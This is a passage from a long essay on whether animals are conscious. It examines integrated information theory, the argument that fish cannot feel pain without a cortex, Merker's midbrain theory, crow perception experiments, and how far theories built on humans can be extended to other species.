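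Tononi uses this difference to explain a puzzling fact about the human brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it to a stroke or injury report no loss of consciousness, though they walk unsteadily and slur their speech. Albantakis and colleagues attribute this to the cerebellum's division into modules with little connection between them. Much of the rear part of the cortex looks more like the lattice. If they are right, the number of neurons an animal has is a poor guide to whether it is conscious.

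### From worms to mammals

Behaviour is also a poor guide to consciousness, according to the theory. Albantakis and colleagues describe three tiny networks that could each open a tollbooth gate after every eighth coin. The networks behave identically and step through matching sequences of internal states. But their units affect one another differently, so the first network has a Phi of 21.01 and the second 3.64. In the third, one unit feeds the other two and receives nothing back, so the network as a whole has a Phi of zero and breaks up into two smaller systems.

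Tononi and Koch ask whether a bee in a maze chooses between left and right consciously, as a person does when deliberating, or the way a person's fingers find the keys when typing. They note that a bee has about 800,000 neurons, with feedback circuits up to ten times as dense as those in the human neocortex. But the cerebellum is also extremely complicated, and they leave open whether the bee's brain is more like the cerebellum or the cortex. They are more confident that other mammals are conscious, because their brains are so similar to ours that only an expert with a microscope could tell a grain of mouse neocortex from a human one.

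Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), who don't hold integrated information theory, also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* that similar behaviour alone does not establish similar experience, though behaviour can be considered alongside other biological evidence. Integrated information theorists have a more specific reason for caution, because they think they know what other evidence to look for.

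Nearly every nervous system has loops and so meets the minimum requirement, including that of the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Some of the worm's neurons are joined by electrical junctions that carry signals both ways, so even two neurons connected this way are more like the copying pair than the one-way pair. The worm may therefore have some phi, and the theory counts any positive amount as consciousness.

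Integrated information theory also gives no reason to deny consciousness to things simpler than worms. Barrett and colleagues argue that it implies a kind of panpsychism, in which all matter belongs at every moment to some conscious system, although nearly all of these systems are tiny and their experience has almost no content. This is compatible with Tononi and Koch's earlier claim that a heap of sand is not conscious, because the heap may not be a single conscious system even if the matter in its grains belongs to many tiny ones.

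This is a serious difficulty for a consciousness sentientist, because the theory would then give moral status to specks of matter as well as to trout. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the smallest cases "proto-consciousness" and reserving "consciousness" for systems above a certain complexity, partly to ease worries about giving too many things rights. That may be sensible, but somebody would have to choose the threshold, and whether a worm or a bee counted as conscious would depend on that choice.

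An affective sentientist can avoid the difficulty by requiring experiences that feel good or bad, but phi does not measure whether experiences feel that way. Albantakis and colleagues leave mood and feeling off their list of axioms because they think an experience without them is conceivable. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could capture a capacity for suffering. Even a reliable phi value for the worm would not show whether anything is unpleasant for it.

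When modules are strongly integrated internally but only weakly linked to each other, the theory treats each one as a separate conscious system. A nervous system built this way might contain several experiences at once, none of them belonging to the whole animal.

### What researchers have computed on worms and flies

Nobody has computed phi for a worm, a fly or any other animal, partly because the calculation is so large. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, is about the simplest case available. If each neuron could only be on or off, the nervous system would have 2^302 possible states, or about 8 followed by 90 zeros, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The experimenter would have to know what the nervous system does next from each state, and then try every cut in every subset of neurons. According to *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*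 (2019), the computing time grows faster than exponentially as units are added.

The other problem, which faster computers would not solve, is that the formula has no definite answer for a real brain. It requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. In a brain, at the levels of detail researchers normally use, what happens next also depends on what happened earlier, and the theory has no agreed rule for dealing with that. The theory also requires searching all levels of detail, from molecules to brain regions, for the one at which phi is highest, and Barrett and colleagues say nobody has investigated how to do this. Researchers have computed phi only for toy networks like the tollbooths.

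For animals, researchers have used substitutes for phi. Antonopoulos, Fokas and Bountis (2015), in *Dynamical Complexity in the C.elegans Neural Network*, simulated 277 of the worm's neurons with standard equations for nerve cells. They sorted the neurons into six groups, averaged the activity in each group, and calculated a statistic related to phi from the six averages. For some strengths of connection, the network generated more information than its parts did separately. This is little evidence about whether the worm is conscious, because the activity was simulated and the researchers ignored the direction of the connections. A one-way link would have counted as a two-way link, which removes the difference that the theory depends on.

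The fly work mostly concerns connectomes, which are maps of neurons and the synapses between them. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that 2,825 of the fruit fly larva's 3,013 neurons form a core in which a signal could travel from any neuron to any other. Another 80 only send signals into the core, 97 only receive signals from it, and 11 connect only with other neurons outside it. Lower-case phi is zero for any set of neurons that is not connected in the way the core is, so the whole set of 3,013 would score zero, while the core might score above zero. But the core's phi could still be tiny, since some of its parts may be only weakly connected to each other.

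Kopel (2026), in *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop*, tested a narrower question, whether three adult flies have a group of neurons in which signals circulate before they leave. Kopel modeled a marker that hops from neuron to neuron at random, more often along connections with more synapses. In the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, the marker took longer to leave than to spread through the group. Kopel found this in two flies, then set five criteria before looking at the data on the third, which met all five. The circuit lies in a region that Barron and Klein had already named in their argument about insect consciousness.

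Kopel's paper is a single-author preprint from December 2026, so other researchers have had almost no time to check it. Kopel registered the criteria in advance, which makes the finding about wiring more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But the third fly passed one criterion narrowly, and would have failed two if connections of fewer than five synapses had been excluded. The pattern also disappeared in a simple model that distinguished neurons that excite their targets from neurons that inhibit them. Kopel did not calculate phi or test the worm, and states that passing the criteria is not evidence of experience. At most, the result identifies a part of the fly's brain worth studying further.

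Even a perfect connectome would not supply the table of probabilities needed to calculate phi. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of 172,433 fly neurons, built from the wiring and not fitted to the fly's behaviour. The simulation reproduced some known pathways, and its failures came from features missing from the wiring diagram, such as an electrical synapse and the brain's ongoing activity. Researchers have also found that signals in the nematode don't spread as its anatomy predicts.

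Recordings of brain activity capture some of what the wiring leaves out, but anything researchers calculate from them is still a substitute for phi. Barrett and colleagues call such measures proxies rather than approximations, because an approximation has a known maximum error. In simple models, different proxies often move in opposite directions when the same setting changes, so one proxy might rank a fly above a worm and another might reverse the order.

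### Grids that outscore people

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that phi is high for systems that nobody would think conscious. His examples include expander graphs, networks in which each unit has few connections but every way of dividing the network severs many links, as a high phi requires. Such a network could do something trivial, or nothing, and its phi would still grow with its size until it passed any value that a human brain might have. Barrett and colleagues discuss a simpler case, a flat grid of inactive logic gates, each connected to its neighbours.

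Integrated information theorists largely accept the result. Albantakis and colleagues say that an inactive system may have an experience of empty space or "pure presence", as long as its units are in working order. To make this less strange, Barrett and colleagues propose describing consciousness along several dimensions, including how much its contents vary over time and how complex they are. An inactive grid would score high on phi but zero on variation and near zero on complexity, so its experience would be minimal however large the grid became.

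That is a fair answer to the charge that the grid would be more conscious than a person, though it still leaves the grid with some consciousness, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. It also weakens part of the theory's appeal for anyone interested in animals, which was that people might be able to compare a bee with a trout using a single number. If phi alone doesn't measure how conscious a grid is, it doesn't measure how conscious a bee is either, and someone would have to decide how to combine the dimensions.

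### Unfolding a conscious network

Doerig and colleagues object to both recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. A feedforward network can do anything a recurrent network does, to any degree of accuracy. One way to build the feedforward version is to unfold the loops over time. For the pair in which A and B copy each other, an engineer could reproduce ten steps of behaviour with a chain that has a new pair of units for each step, where each pair copies the one before it. The output is the same, but every signal travels forward and phi is zero.

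Suppose somebody unfolded an entire human brain in this way. The unfolded version would answer every question as the original did, including questions about the taste of coffee. A theorist who accepts that it is conscious must give up the claim that loops are necessary. If the theorist denies that it is conscious, no experiment on what the two systems say or do can support the denial, because the results would be identical. Doerig and colleagues argue that the theorist can't appeal to the difference in brain activity either, because the dispute is about which brain activity goes with consciousness. They conclude that theories of this kind are "either false or outside the realm of science".

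Tononi's side had already conceded that a feedforward network can match a recurrent one's behaviour. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a recurrent system and a feedforward twin that behave the same way over several steps, and calls the twin an unconscious "zombie". The dispute is over what follows from this match in behaviour.

One reply is that the feedforward twin is unrealistic. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unfolding a human-sized brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources, and the twin would stop matching the original once someone interfered with it. This is a good reason to think that evolution has not given any animal an unfolded brain. If loops do matter, complicated behaviour in a real animal is therefore some evidence that its brain has them. But this reply doesn't explain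 why loops should matter. For certain simple computations, Hanson and Walker construct a feedforward twin with exactly as many internal states as the original. The two differ only in which pattern of ones and zeros stands for which state, and it is hard to believe that this could make the difference between having experiences and having none.

A stronger reply is that the argument would discredit too many theories. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) uses Ned Block's example of Blockhead, a robot that acts exactly like a person by looking up each response in an enormous table. Blockhead has no global workspace and no thoughts about its own mental states, yet it passes every behavioural test. If identical behaviour were enough to discredit theories about loops, it would equally discredit the workspace and higher-order theories, and perhaps any theory about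 what goes on between input and output. Usher and colleagues conclude that the mistake is restricting the evidence to behaviour, and that brain activity and people's knowledge of their own experience should count too.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, had already rejected the appeal to first-person knowledge. If experience can disappear while every report stays the same, then reports of experience can't be trusted, and the axioms of integrated information theory rest on such reports. This is a problem for the theory's foundations, but it doesn't restore the original conclusion, because Blockhead shows that the same doubt applies to theories that Doerig and colleagues wanted to keep.

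For animals, the unfolding argument weakens the theory premise, which infers experience from loops in a nervous system. It doesn't affect the empirical premise that animals such as worms and bees have these loops.

### Whether anyone could test it

Integrated information theory has inspired experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into a person's brain and record the electrical response across the scalp. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, while in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. The perturbational complexity index, a score based on this response, now helps doctors assess brain-injured patients who can't respond.

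These results fit the theory, but Barrett and colleagues point out that they also fit others, arguably including global workspace theory. They distinguish a weak version of the theory, in which integration and information help to explain consciousness in humans, from a strong version, in which consciousness is identical to what the formula describes in any physical system. The experiments support the weak version. Only the strong version would let us draw any conclusion about a worm from its phi, and that version has much less support.

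Some scientists have gone further and called the theory pseudoscience. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* reports that they stressed how implausible it is that an inactive grid could be conscious, and adds that no prediction specific to the theory has been confirmed. The label seems too harsh for a theory that led to a working clinical test. Murray and colleagues call it "empirically grounded" but note that critics consider some of its claims unfalsifiable.

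The theory's most distinctive predictions are hard to check. Suppose that some neurons in a woman's visual cortex are silent and would stay silent for the next second. According to Albantakis and colleagues, these neurons still contribute to her experience because they could have fired, so disabling them would change what she experiences. But since they were sending no signals anyway, the rest of her brain would carry on as before, and she would report that nothing had happened.

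Usher and colleagues recommend that researchers test theories of consciousness on humans first and set aside systems very different from us. If researchers followed this advice, they would not yet have an agreed way to interpret a bee's phi, even if they could calculate it exactly.

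## Can an animal feel without a cortex?

Workspace theory and integrated information theory allow, at least in principle, that many kinds of tissue could support consciousness. Whether any tissue in a fish's brain does so is a separate and often bitter dispute. Some neuroscientists think pain requires a cortex, or something organised very like one. Others think the midbrain and the structures around it, which every vertebrate has, are enough.

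### The argument from the missing cortex

James Rose published a well-known version of the argument in 2002. Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, sets out its three premises:

1. What an animal does in response to a stimulus is different from what it experiences.
2. In humans, awareness of a stimulus depends on the cerebral cortex.
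3. Fish have neither a cerebral cortex nor a homologue of one, meaning a structure inherited from the same ancestral part.

Rose concluded that fish cannot feel pain or fear. The first premise is hard to deny, because people with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a leg away when something harms the foot, although they feel nothing there. The second also has wide support, and *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* calls it the consensus view in neuroscience. The third is less secure, since Key himself says that researchers believe one part of the fish forebrain is homologous to the neocortex, though this remains controversial.

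Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the second is only about humans. Humans can't take in oxygen without lungs, but trout do it with gills. Rose also needs the premise that only a cortex can produce feeling.

Key tries to supply it by asking what the cortex has that makes experience possible. He lists separate regions for different senses, maps that preserve the layout of the body or the visual field, layers, columns of neurons that work as units, and strong connections within and between regions. He argues that a vertebrate can feel pain only if its brain has all of these or something that does the same job. In fish, the pallium, the part of the forebrain from which the mammalian cortex develops, has no layers, and visual information seems to spread across it instead of forming maps. The midbrain and hindbrain of some fish do have layers and column-like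 units, but Key says they lack the necessary long-range and looping connections.

Key's evidence that these features matter comes mostly from mammals. When researchers use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback to the primary visual cortex, people become less aware of what is in front of them. When researchers disrupt the layers of a mouse's cortex by deleting a gene, the mouse has neurological problems. The first result is relevant to consciousness, but the second shows only that a mouse's cortex works badly without its layers, and such a mouse may still feel pain. Key also argues that the fish pallium can't separate signals finely enough for a pinprick, heat and cold to feel different. He may be right, but a fish could still have a single crude feeling that was simply bad, which is all that affective sentientism requires.

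### What a sceptic can grant

The biologist Lynne Sneddon has done much of the work that Rose and Key criticise, including the experiments in which trout rubbed less after morphine. A sceptic can accept these results without accepting that the trout were in pain. Rats injected in the paw with formalin, an irritant, shake, lick and groom the paw. Key reports that they still do this after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain, which is where he thinks pain arises. If pain does arise there, an animal can tend a wound without feeling it. The morphine circulated through the whole fish, so it could have blocked the signal in the spinal cord or brainstem before the signal reached anything capable of feeling.

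The rat experiments suggest a way to test this. Morphine reduced the response only in rats whose forebrain was still connected. Researchers could repeat Sneddon's experiment on trout after removing the telencephalon, the front part of the forebrain, which contains the pallium. If morphine no longer reduced the rubbing, it would be much harder to say that the drug only blocks a signal lower down. Key would still not accept that trout feel pain, because he requires the right anatomy as well as the right response to the drug.

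Other experiments test learning. In one common design, a light comes on in one half of a tank, followed by an electric shock. Fish first learn to escape to the other half when the shock starts and, after more trials, to leave when they see the light. Rats learn similar tasks, and Key considers this consistent with their feeling pain, partly because rats without a working cerebrum fail to learn them. But fish whose forebrain has been removed still escape the shock as quickly as before, and many still learn to avoid it, though more slowly. Key concludes that the fish attach an inborn escape reflex to a new trigger. This is possible, since even a rat spinal cord disconnected from the brain can learn avoidance.

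According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*, a 1970 experiment found that pike could learn to avoid artificial lures for up to a year after a single hooking. Even if the pike remembered for that long that the lure was dangerous, this doesn't show that the hook hurt. A hooked pike also struggles against a line and usually ends up out of the water, so even if it felt something bad, this may not have been pain from the hook.

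Judgement-bias tests look for something more like a mood. Researchers usually give an animal an ambiguous cue, partway between one that has meant a reward and one that has not, and see whether it behaves as if it expects the reward. In a 2022 experiment that the encyclopedia cites, a surprising reward made fish more optimistic as they explored a maze, and being caught briefly in a net made them more pessimistic. This is better evidence than a withdrawal or an escape, because the net was gone by the time the fish made their choices, so a reflex to it can't explain the result. But a sceptic can say that the net left the fish in a more cautious state that did not feel like anything.

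Key also cites the behavior of injured fish as evidence against fish pain. Fish with part or all of the tail fin cut off still swim continuously against a current, and fish with fin rot eat and swim normally. If pain exists to make animals protect injuries, he argues, these fish should have rested the fin. Mammals do try to keep weight off sore feet. But according to the encyclopedia, trout, goldfish and zebrafish move protectively after some injuries. The fin results are a reason to doubt that every injury hurts a fish as it would hurt a mammal, but they are weak evidence that no injury hurts a fish.

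Those who argue that fish feel pain accept that no single study is decisive and rely on the overall pattern of evidence. That pattern makes it unlikely that fish have only simple reflexes. It is weaker evidence against the view that fish detect damage, evaluate it, remember it and change their behaviour for some time afterwards without feeling anything. Anyone who holds this view needs a reason to think that rats feel pain and fish don't, and Rose and Key's reason is that fish lack a cortex.

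### The same fish, with a midbrain theory

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, offers a theory that would change how we interpret those operations on fish. To choose its next act, an animal has to work out what is around it, what it needs and what it could do. Merker argues that vertebrates bring this information together in the upper brainstem, by which he means the region from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the forebrain, and that this makes them conscious. In his view, the cortex, which expanded much later, supplies far richer information, but a basic kind of experience doesn't depend on it.

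A goldfish without a telencephalon still has most of this system. It also still flees an electric shock, which Key takes to show that fleeing doesn't require feeling. But if Merker is right, the goldfish may still have feelings after losing its telencephalon. We can't determine which of them is right by watching the goldfish. Key adds that fish still startle after researchers remove the tectum, the main part of the midbrain roof, and he infers that the tectum has no special circuitry for pain. But startling is a reflex, and if reflexes aren't evidence of pain, the fact that fish still startle can't show where pain arises.

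Merker's idea began with operations for epilepsy. In the 1950s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper described 750 of these operations, in which patients had only a local anaesthetic and could talk while surgeons removed large pieces of cortex. The patients lost particular abilities, but removing the tissue never interrupted their consciousness. Penfield and Jasper concluded that the key mechanism of consciousness was in the upper brainstem, though they did not think it worked independently of the cortex. The surgeons never removed the whole cortex, and adults with massive damage to both sides of it usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which in an adult normally receives signals from the cortex.

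### Children born with little cortex

The most important evidence for Merker's theory comes from children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of the cortex before birth, often because its blood supply fails. Merker joined an internet support group for their families, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and saved about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. The children smiled and laughed, cried and arched their backs, and preferred certain people, toys and tunes. When a familiar adult played with a child, the child could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement.

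He and Barb Aleman, who had founded the group, later surveyed 108 caregivers. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, report that 96 percent of those who answered the question said that their child felt pain, usually because the child cried. Parents who volunteer for such a survey may well see more in a child's behaviour than a stranger would. But 91 percent said that they had never seen the child touch, rub or turn to a part of the body that hurt, although a hopeful parent could easily have remembered an instance. This suggests that the caregivers did not simply invent behaviour, but it doesn't show that they were right to interpret the crying as pain. If they were right, a creature can feel pain without tending its injuries, which further weakens Key's argument from damaged fins, though these children also have severe difficulty moving.

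Critics reply that many of the children have some cortex left, which could be producing whatever they experience. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* notes that part of the occipital lobe may survive. Merker answers that the occipital lobe deals with vision, whereas the part of the cortex that deals with hearing hardly ever survives. If the remaining cortex explained the children's abilities, they should see better than they hear. In the survey, 93 percent of caregivers said that their child could hear, but only 31 percent said without qualification that their child could see.

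This is good evidence that the children respond to sound without an auditory cortex, but weaker evidence that they experience anything without a cortex, since the remaining cortical tissue might still contribute to experience. Merker also mentions a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She had no brain tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus did not work, yet she smiled in the ordinary human way. Leftover cortex can't explain her smile, but a smile alone is little evidence that she felt anything.

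Birch identifies a deeper weakness in the argument, which is that it relies on analogy. We take the children's laughter and crying as signs of experience because experience usually causes them in other children. Somebody who rejects this kind of argument for trout can reject it for the children too. Merker's theory therefore can't do much to strengthen the behavioural evidence about fish, because the theory rests partly on the same kind of evidence.

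Blindsight is the other main objection. DB's visual cortex was damaged, but patients like him have an intact midbrain. If the midbrain were enough for visual experience, he should have seen the objects whose locations he could only guess. One could answer that DB did see them in some way that he couldn't report, but then it is hard to know what evidence would count against the theory.

Merker's point about adult brain damage suggests a better answer. DB's midbrain had worked with a visual cortex for years before he lost part of that cortex, and may have come to depend on it. The midbrain of a fish, or of a child who loses the cortex before birth, never had the chance to develop that dependence. This would explain why blindsight patients report no experience in the affected part of the visual field even if fish can see consciously. It also makes the theory harder to test, since nearly all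 adults who can describe their experiences grew up with a cortex. Blindsight is strong evidence against the claim that a midbrain is always enough for visual experience, but much weaker evidence about pain in an animal that has never had a cortex.

### What crows can do without one

Birds are a better test of whether another structure can perform the cortex's functions, because they are intelligent and their brains are organised very differently from ours. Their ancestors separated from those of mammals about 320 million years ago. Key accepts that birds have the brain structures needed for consciousness, on the grounds that regions of the bird pallium act like cortical layers and have the maps and connections he requires. He therefore doesn't believe an animal needs a mammalian neocortex to feel pain.

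Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert looked for more direct evidence in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020). They trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint grey square. Wagener and Nieder describe each trial in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*. A crow faced a screen and kept its head still. After 600 milliseconds of darkness, the square appeared for 300 milliseconds in half of the trials, and in the rest the screen stayed black. The crow then waited 2.5 seconds until a coloured square signalled how to answer.

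| What the crow had seen | Red signal | Blue signal |
|---|---|---|
| A grey square | Move the head | Keep still |
| No grey square | Keep still | Move the head |

The crow earned food by answering correctly. Since it couldn't know which colour was coming, it couldn't prepare a movement during the delay. Any brain activity that matched its answer before the colour appeared must have reflected what it had perceived, or its decision about that, rather than a head movement.

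The most informative trials used squares so faint that the crows reported them about half the time. The square was equally bright whether or not the crow reported it, so its brightness could not explain a difference in brain activity between these trials. The researchers recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area at the back of the bird forebrain that does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, reports that 262 of the 488 recorded neurons responded to the task. Some fired as soon as the square appeared, and their activity mostly followed its brightness. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity predicted what the crow would report, even when it reported a square that had never appeared.

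Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, compares this later activity to ignition in workspace theory. But the researchers recorded from only one area, and Nieder says that showing the signal spreads across the brain would require recording from several areas at once.

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that the experiment shows that the crow made a perceptual decision, not that it had an experience. The delay separates the crow's decision from its movement, but the design does not separate the decision from the feeling of seeing. A crow that detected the square, remembered it and felt nothing could produce the same results. The objection is correct, and Gutfreund accepts that it applies equally to similar experiments on monkeys. The crow experiment better supports a narrower conclusion, that anyone who takes this kind of activity in a monkey's cortex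 as evidence of consciousness has no good reason to dismiss it in a crow merely because the crow has no layered cortex.

In the same issue of *Science*, however, other researchers reported that the sensory areas of the bird pallium have layers and columns much like those of a cortex, though the area that Nieder and his colleagues recorded from does not. Someone who thinks experience requires a cortex, or something like one, could say that the layered areas produce the crow's experience and that the unlayered area only uses the result.

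Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, review the evidence theory by theory. They conclude that birds mostly meet the requirements of workspace theory, since the bird forebrain has a core of highly connected hubs much like that of mammals. They say the same of recurrent processing theory, because the bird visual system has the necessary loops. However, nobody has switched the loops off to see whether a bird stops perceiving. The requirements of integrated information theory remain unmet, partly because nobody has measured the complexity of a bird's brain responses when it is awake, asleep and under anaesthesia. They consider the findings too limited for a strong conclusion.

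None of this shows that fish are conscious. Key says a trout's forebrain lacks the hubs and maps that a crow's has. Researchers would have to look for similar activity in fish to learn whether any part of their brains performs the same function.

### "No cortex, no pain" as a premise

If "cortex" means the layered neocortex of mammals, the premise implies that birds feel no pain, which Key rejects. If it means a cortex or anything that does the same job, the premise is much more plausible, but then a trout's lack of a neocortex isn't enough to show that it feels no pain. We would also have to know which features of the cortex matter for feeling and show that nothing in the trout provides them. Key's list of these features is a reasonable guess, but it is based on animals that have all of them together, so it can't show that each one is necessary. He also has to decide how loosely to interpret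 "the same job", because a strict interpretation might exclude crows and a looser one might include some fish.

The case for Merker's claim that a working midbrain is sufficient for consciousness is not strong enough to prove that a trout feels pain. But concluding that a hook can't hurt a trout requires confidence that only a cortex can produce pain, and the evidence for that comes overwhelmingly from humans and other mammals, which have a cortex.

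The premise that pain requires a cortex would also apply to children with hydranencephaly, who are born with almost no cortex. Merker reports that their parents often surprise medical staff by asking for pain relief during invasive procedures. Someone who would insist on pain relief for such a child might do so because some cortex remains, or because they think we have a special duty to humans. But if they think the child might be in pain even without the remaining cortex, they already doubt the premise and should not use it to dismiss the possibility that trout feel pain.

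Specialists remain divided. Key renewed the argument in a 2016 article that drew 46 commentaries, and Ben Diggles and colleagues defended scepticism again in 2024. The review *Fish welfare in a changing world* says that its authors range from strong sceptics about fish pain to people who fully accept it. A European Food Safety Authority panel, quoted in *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)*, took the more cautious position that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear". That seems about right. The missing cortex is a reason to be less confident that a trout feels pain than that a dog does, but not enough to conclude that the trout feels nothing.

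## Can a theory built on humans settle the question for other animals?

The dispute about fish depended on whether a requirement drawn from humans and other mammals applies to animals without a cortex. Every theory of consciousness faces a similar problem, because its evidence comes mostly from people. The table shows what each theory implies about whether six animals are conscious. "No answer" means that the theory, as its defenders state it, doesn't settle the question.

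| Theory | Mouse | Crow | Trout | Octopus | Honeybee | Nematode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace, as a theory of humans | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Global workspace, extended to animals | Probably | Probably | Perhaps | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Higher-order theory, demanding version | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
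| Recurrent processing, taken literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated information | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Cortex or equivalent (Key) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Midbrain (Merker) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No answer | Yes, if part of its brain does the same job | No answer |
| Attention and working memory (Prinz) | Yes | Yes | No answer | No answer | Yes | No answer |
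| Unlimited associative learning | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | No answer |
| Warm-bloodedness (Humphrey) | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The row for the philosopher Jesse Prinz reflects his view that a perception becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory. Branding reports in *Can a marker approach exclude?* that Prinz thinks mammals, birds and even insects may meet this condition, but finds the evidence on fish and octopuses thin. Humphrey's row reflects his suggestion that consciousness is linked to warm blood, a suggestion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls speculative.

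Most of the theories suggest that mice are conscious, but their implications for trout and bees differ sharply. Counting the theories on each side wouldn't help, because some have far better evidence than others, and those with the best evidence tend to have the fewest implications for animals.

### Strong evidence or wide reach

Birch explains that the best evidence for workspace theory comes from healthy adults who can say what they saw and what they missed. This evidence supports the claim that a full human workspace, with its connections to speech, planning and reasoning, is sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal has one.

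To apply the theory to a mouse, a workspace theorist has to remove some human abilities from its condition for consciousness. She might remove speech, then the ability to think about other minds, and so on. If she removes too much, any network that broadcasts information will count as conscious, even one in a very simple robot. To know where to stop, she would first have to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, and that is what she wanted the theory to tell her.

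Merker's midbrain theory could apply to many more animals than workspace theory, including bees, but testing it requires people without a working cortex, who can't describe their experiences. Barron and Klein, who extend the theory to insects, also cite brain scans of people waking from anaesthesia. Midbrain activity returned with only a little activity in the cortex, and the researchers counted people as conscious once they opened their eyes on command. Birch replies that unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands, and that someone who is only half awake can't say whether she heard the instruction.

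He calls this the dilemma of demandingness. The weaker a theorist makes the condition for consciousness, the more animals can meet it, but the less evidence there is from humans that it is sufficient.

The dilemma is less severe for abilities that people can lose and regain. A woman who loses her speech after a stroke and later recovers it can say whether she had experiences in the meantime. Cases like hers could justify removing speech from the condition, which would strengthen the case for the mouse. They are unlikely to strengthen the case for the bee, because someone who had lost nearly everything that a bee lacks would probably have nothing to report afterwards.

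### How much detail to keep

The philosopher Henry Shevlin describes a related difficulty in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). A theory identifies a mechanism in humans, but that mechanism can be described in more or less detail. Dehaene has written that "consciousness is just brain-wide information sharing", and also that the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state. A bee might meet the first description but not the second. We can't use human experiments to choose between these descriptions, because the people in them share information across the brain and can also report it.

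A theorist could require other animals to match humans in every detail the theory describes, or only in the most general terms. Shevlin rejects the strict requirement because it excludes animals that seem obviously conscious, and the loose one because it includes systems that seem obviously not conscious.

De Weerd (2024) argues in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness* that theorists can use several descriptions of a theory at once, instead of choosing one, and treat each as a marker with its own weight. For example, if workspace theory were true, a system with all the human components might have a 0.9 probability of being conscious, while one that merely shares information across its brain might have a probability of 0.2. The theory would then provide some evidence about whether the bee is conscious without settling the question.

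This is a good answer to the charge that a theory can only yield a yes, a no or no verdict. It also lets a theorist rank animals without exact numbers, since a mouse that meets a more detailed description than a bee should score higher. But the specificity problem returns when someone has to choose the weights. If brain-wide sharing is all that consciousness requires, the second figure should be close to 1, and if speech is necessary, it should be 0. Human evidence doesn't favour 0.2 over 0.7, for the same reason that it doesn't favour one description over the other. De Weerd acknowledges that calibrating the weights and deciding which theory to apply are both unsolved problems.

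### Same effect, same cause

Perhaps we don't need a theory to tell which animals are conscious. People identified gold by its shine and softness long before anyone knew its atomic structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes researchers who hope to identify consciousness in a similar way.

Michael Tye's version relies on a rule he takes from Newton, that the same effects have the same causes. If pain makes a person jump back from a hot pan, we may infer that pain causes similar behaviour in an animal, unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think that something else is causing the animal's behaviour.

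Learned avoidance shows how much Tye's rule depends on defeaters. A person who has burned herself on a stove avoids it afterwards, partly because it hurt. But nematodes learn avoidance too, and so do rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain. Without defeaters, Tye's rule would imply that the disconnected cord feels pain. Birch thinks it would be credulous to attribute pain to the cord on this evidence, though he doesn't claim to know that it feels nothing.

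The obvious defeater is that the cord has no brain attached. But a sceptic will also call a trout's lack of a cortex a defeater. Tye disagrees, citing the children with hydranencephaly, as Merker does. Birch points out that Tye now needs the same disputed evidence that a theory would need. The problem is worse for crabs and bees, because their whole nervous system differs from ours and Tye needs a reason to think that none of the differences matter. He thinks that having only about 300 neurons counts against the nematode being conscious, but that also assumes something about what consciousness requires.

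Tye's rule works best for animals that closely resemble us, because a sceptic has fewer differences to cite. It is a reasonable way to argue that a mouse feels pain. The case for pain in bees depends almost entirely on which differences matter, and the rule doesn't specify them.

### Hiding a stimulus from a bee

Birch proposes a compromise he calls theory-light. Its one assumption, the facilitation hypothesis, is that a cluster of mental abilities is easier to apply to something perceived consciously than to something perceived unconsciously. This hypothesis is compatible with workspace, midbrain and higher-order theories of consciousness, but not with the view that consciousness makes no difference to thinking.

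Experiments on people suggest three abilities that might belong to the cluster. The best known is trace conditioning, or learning across a gap in time, which Ginsburg and Jablonka also require. Clark and Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at one eye. When the puff came one second after the tone ended, only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink at the tone. When the tone was still playing as the puff came, even distracted people who hadn't noticed the connection learned to blink. Other researchers doubt that unaware people can learn even this easier version, but if they're right, that wouldn't weaken the link between awareness and trace conditioning.

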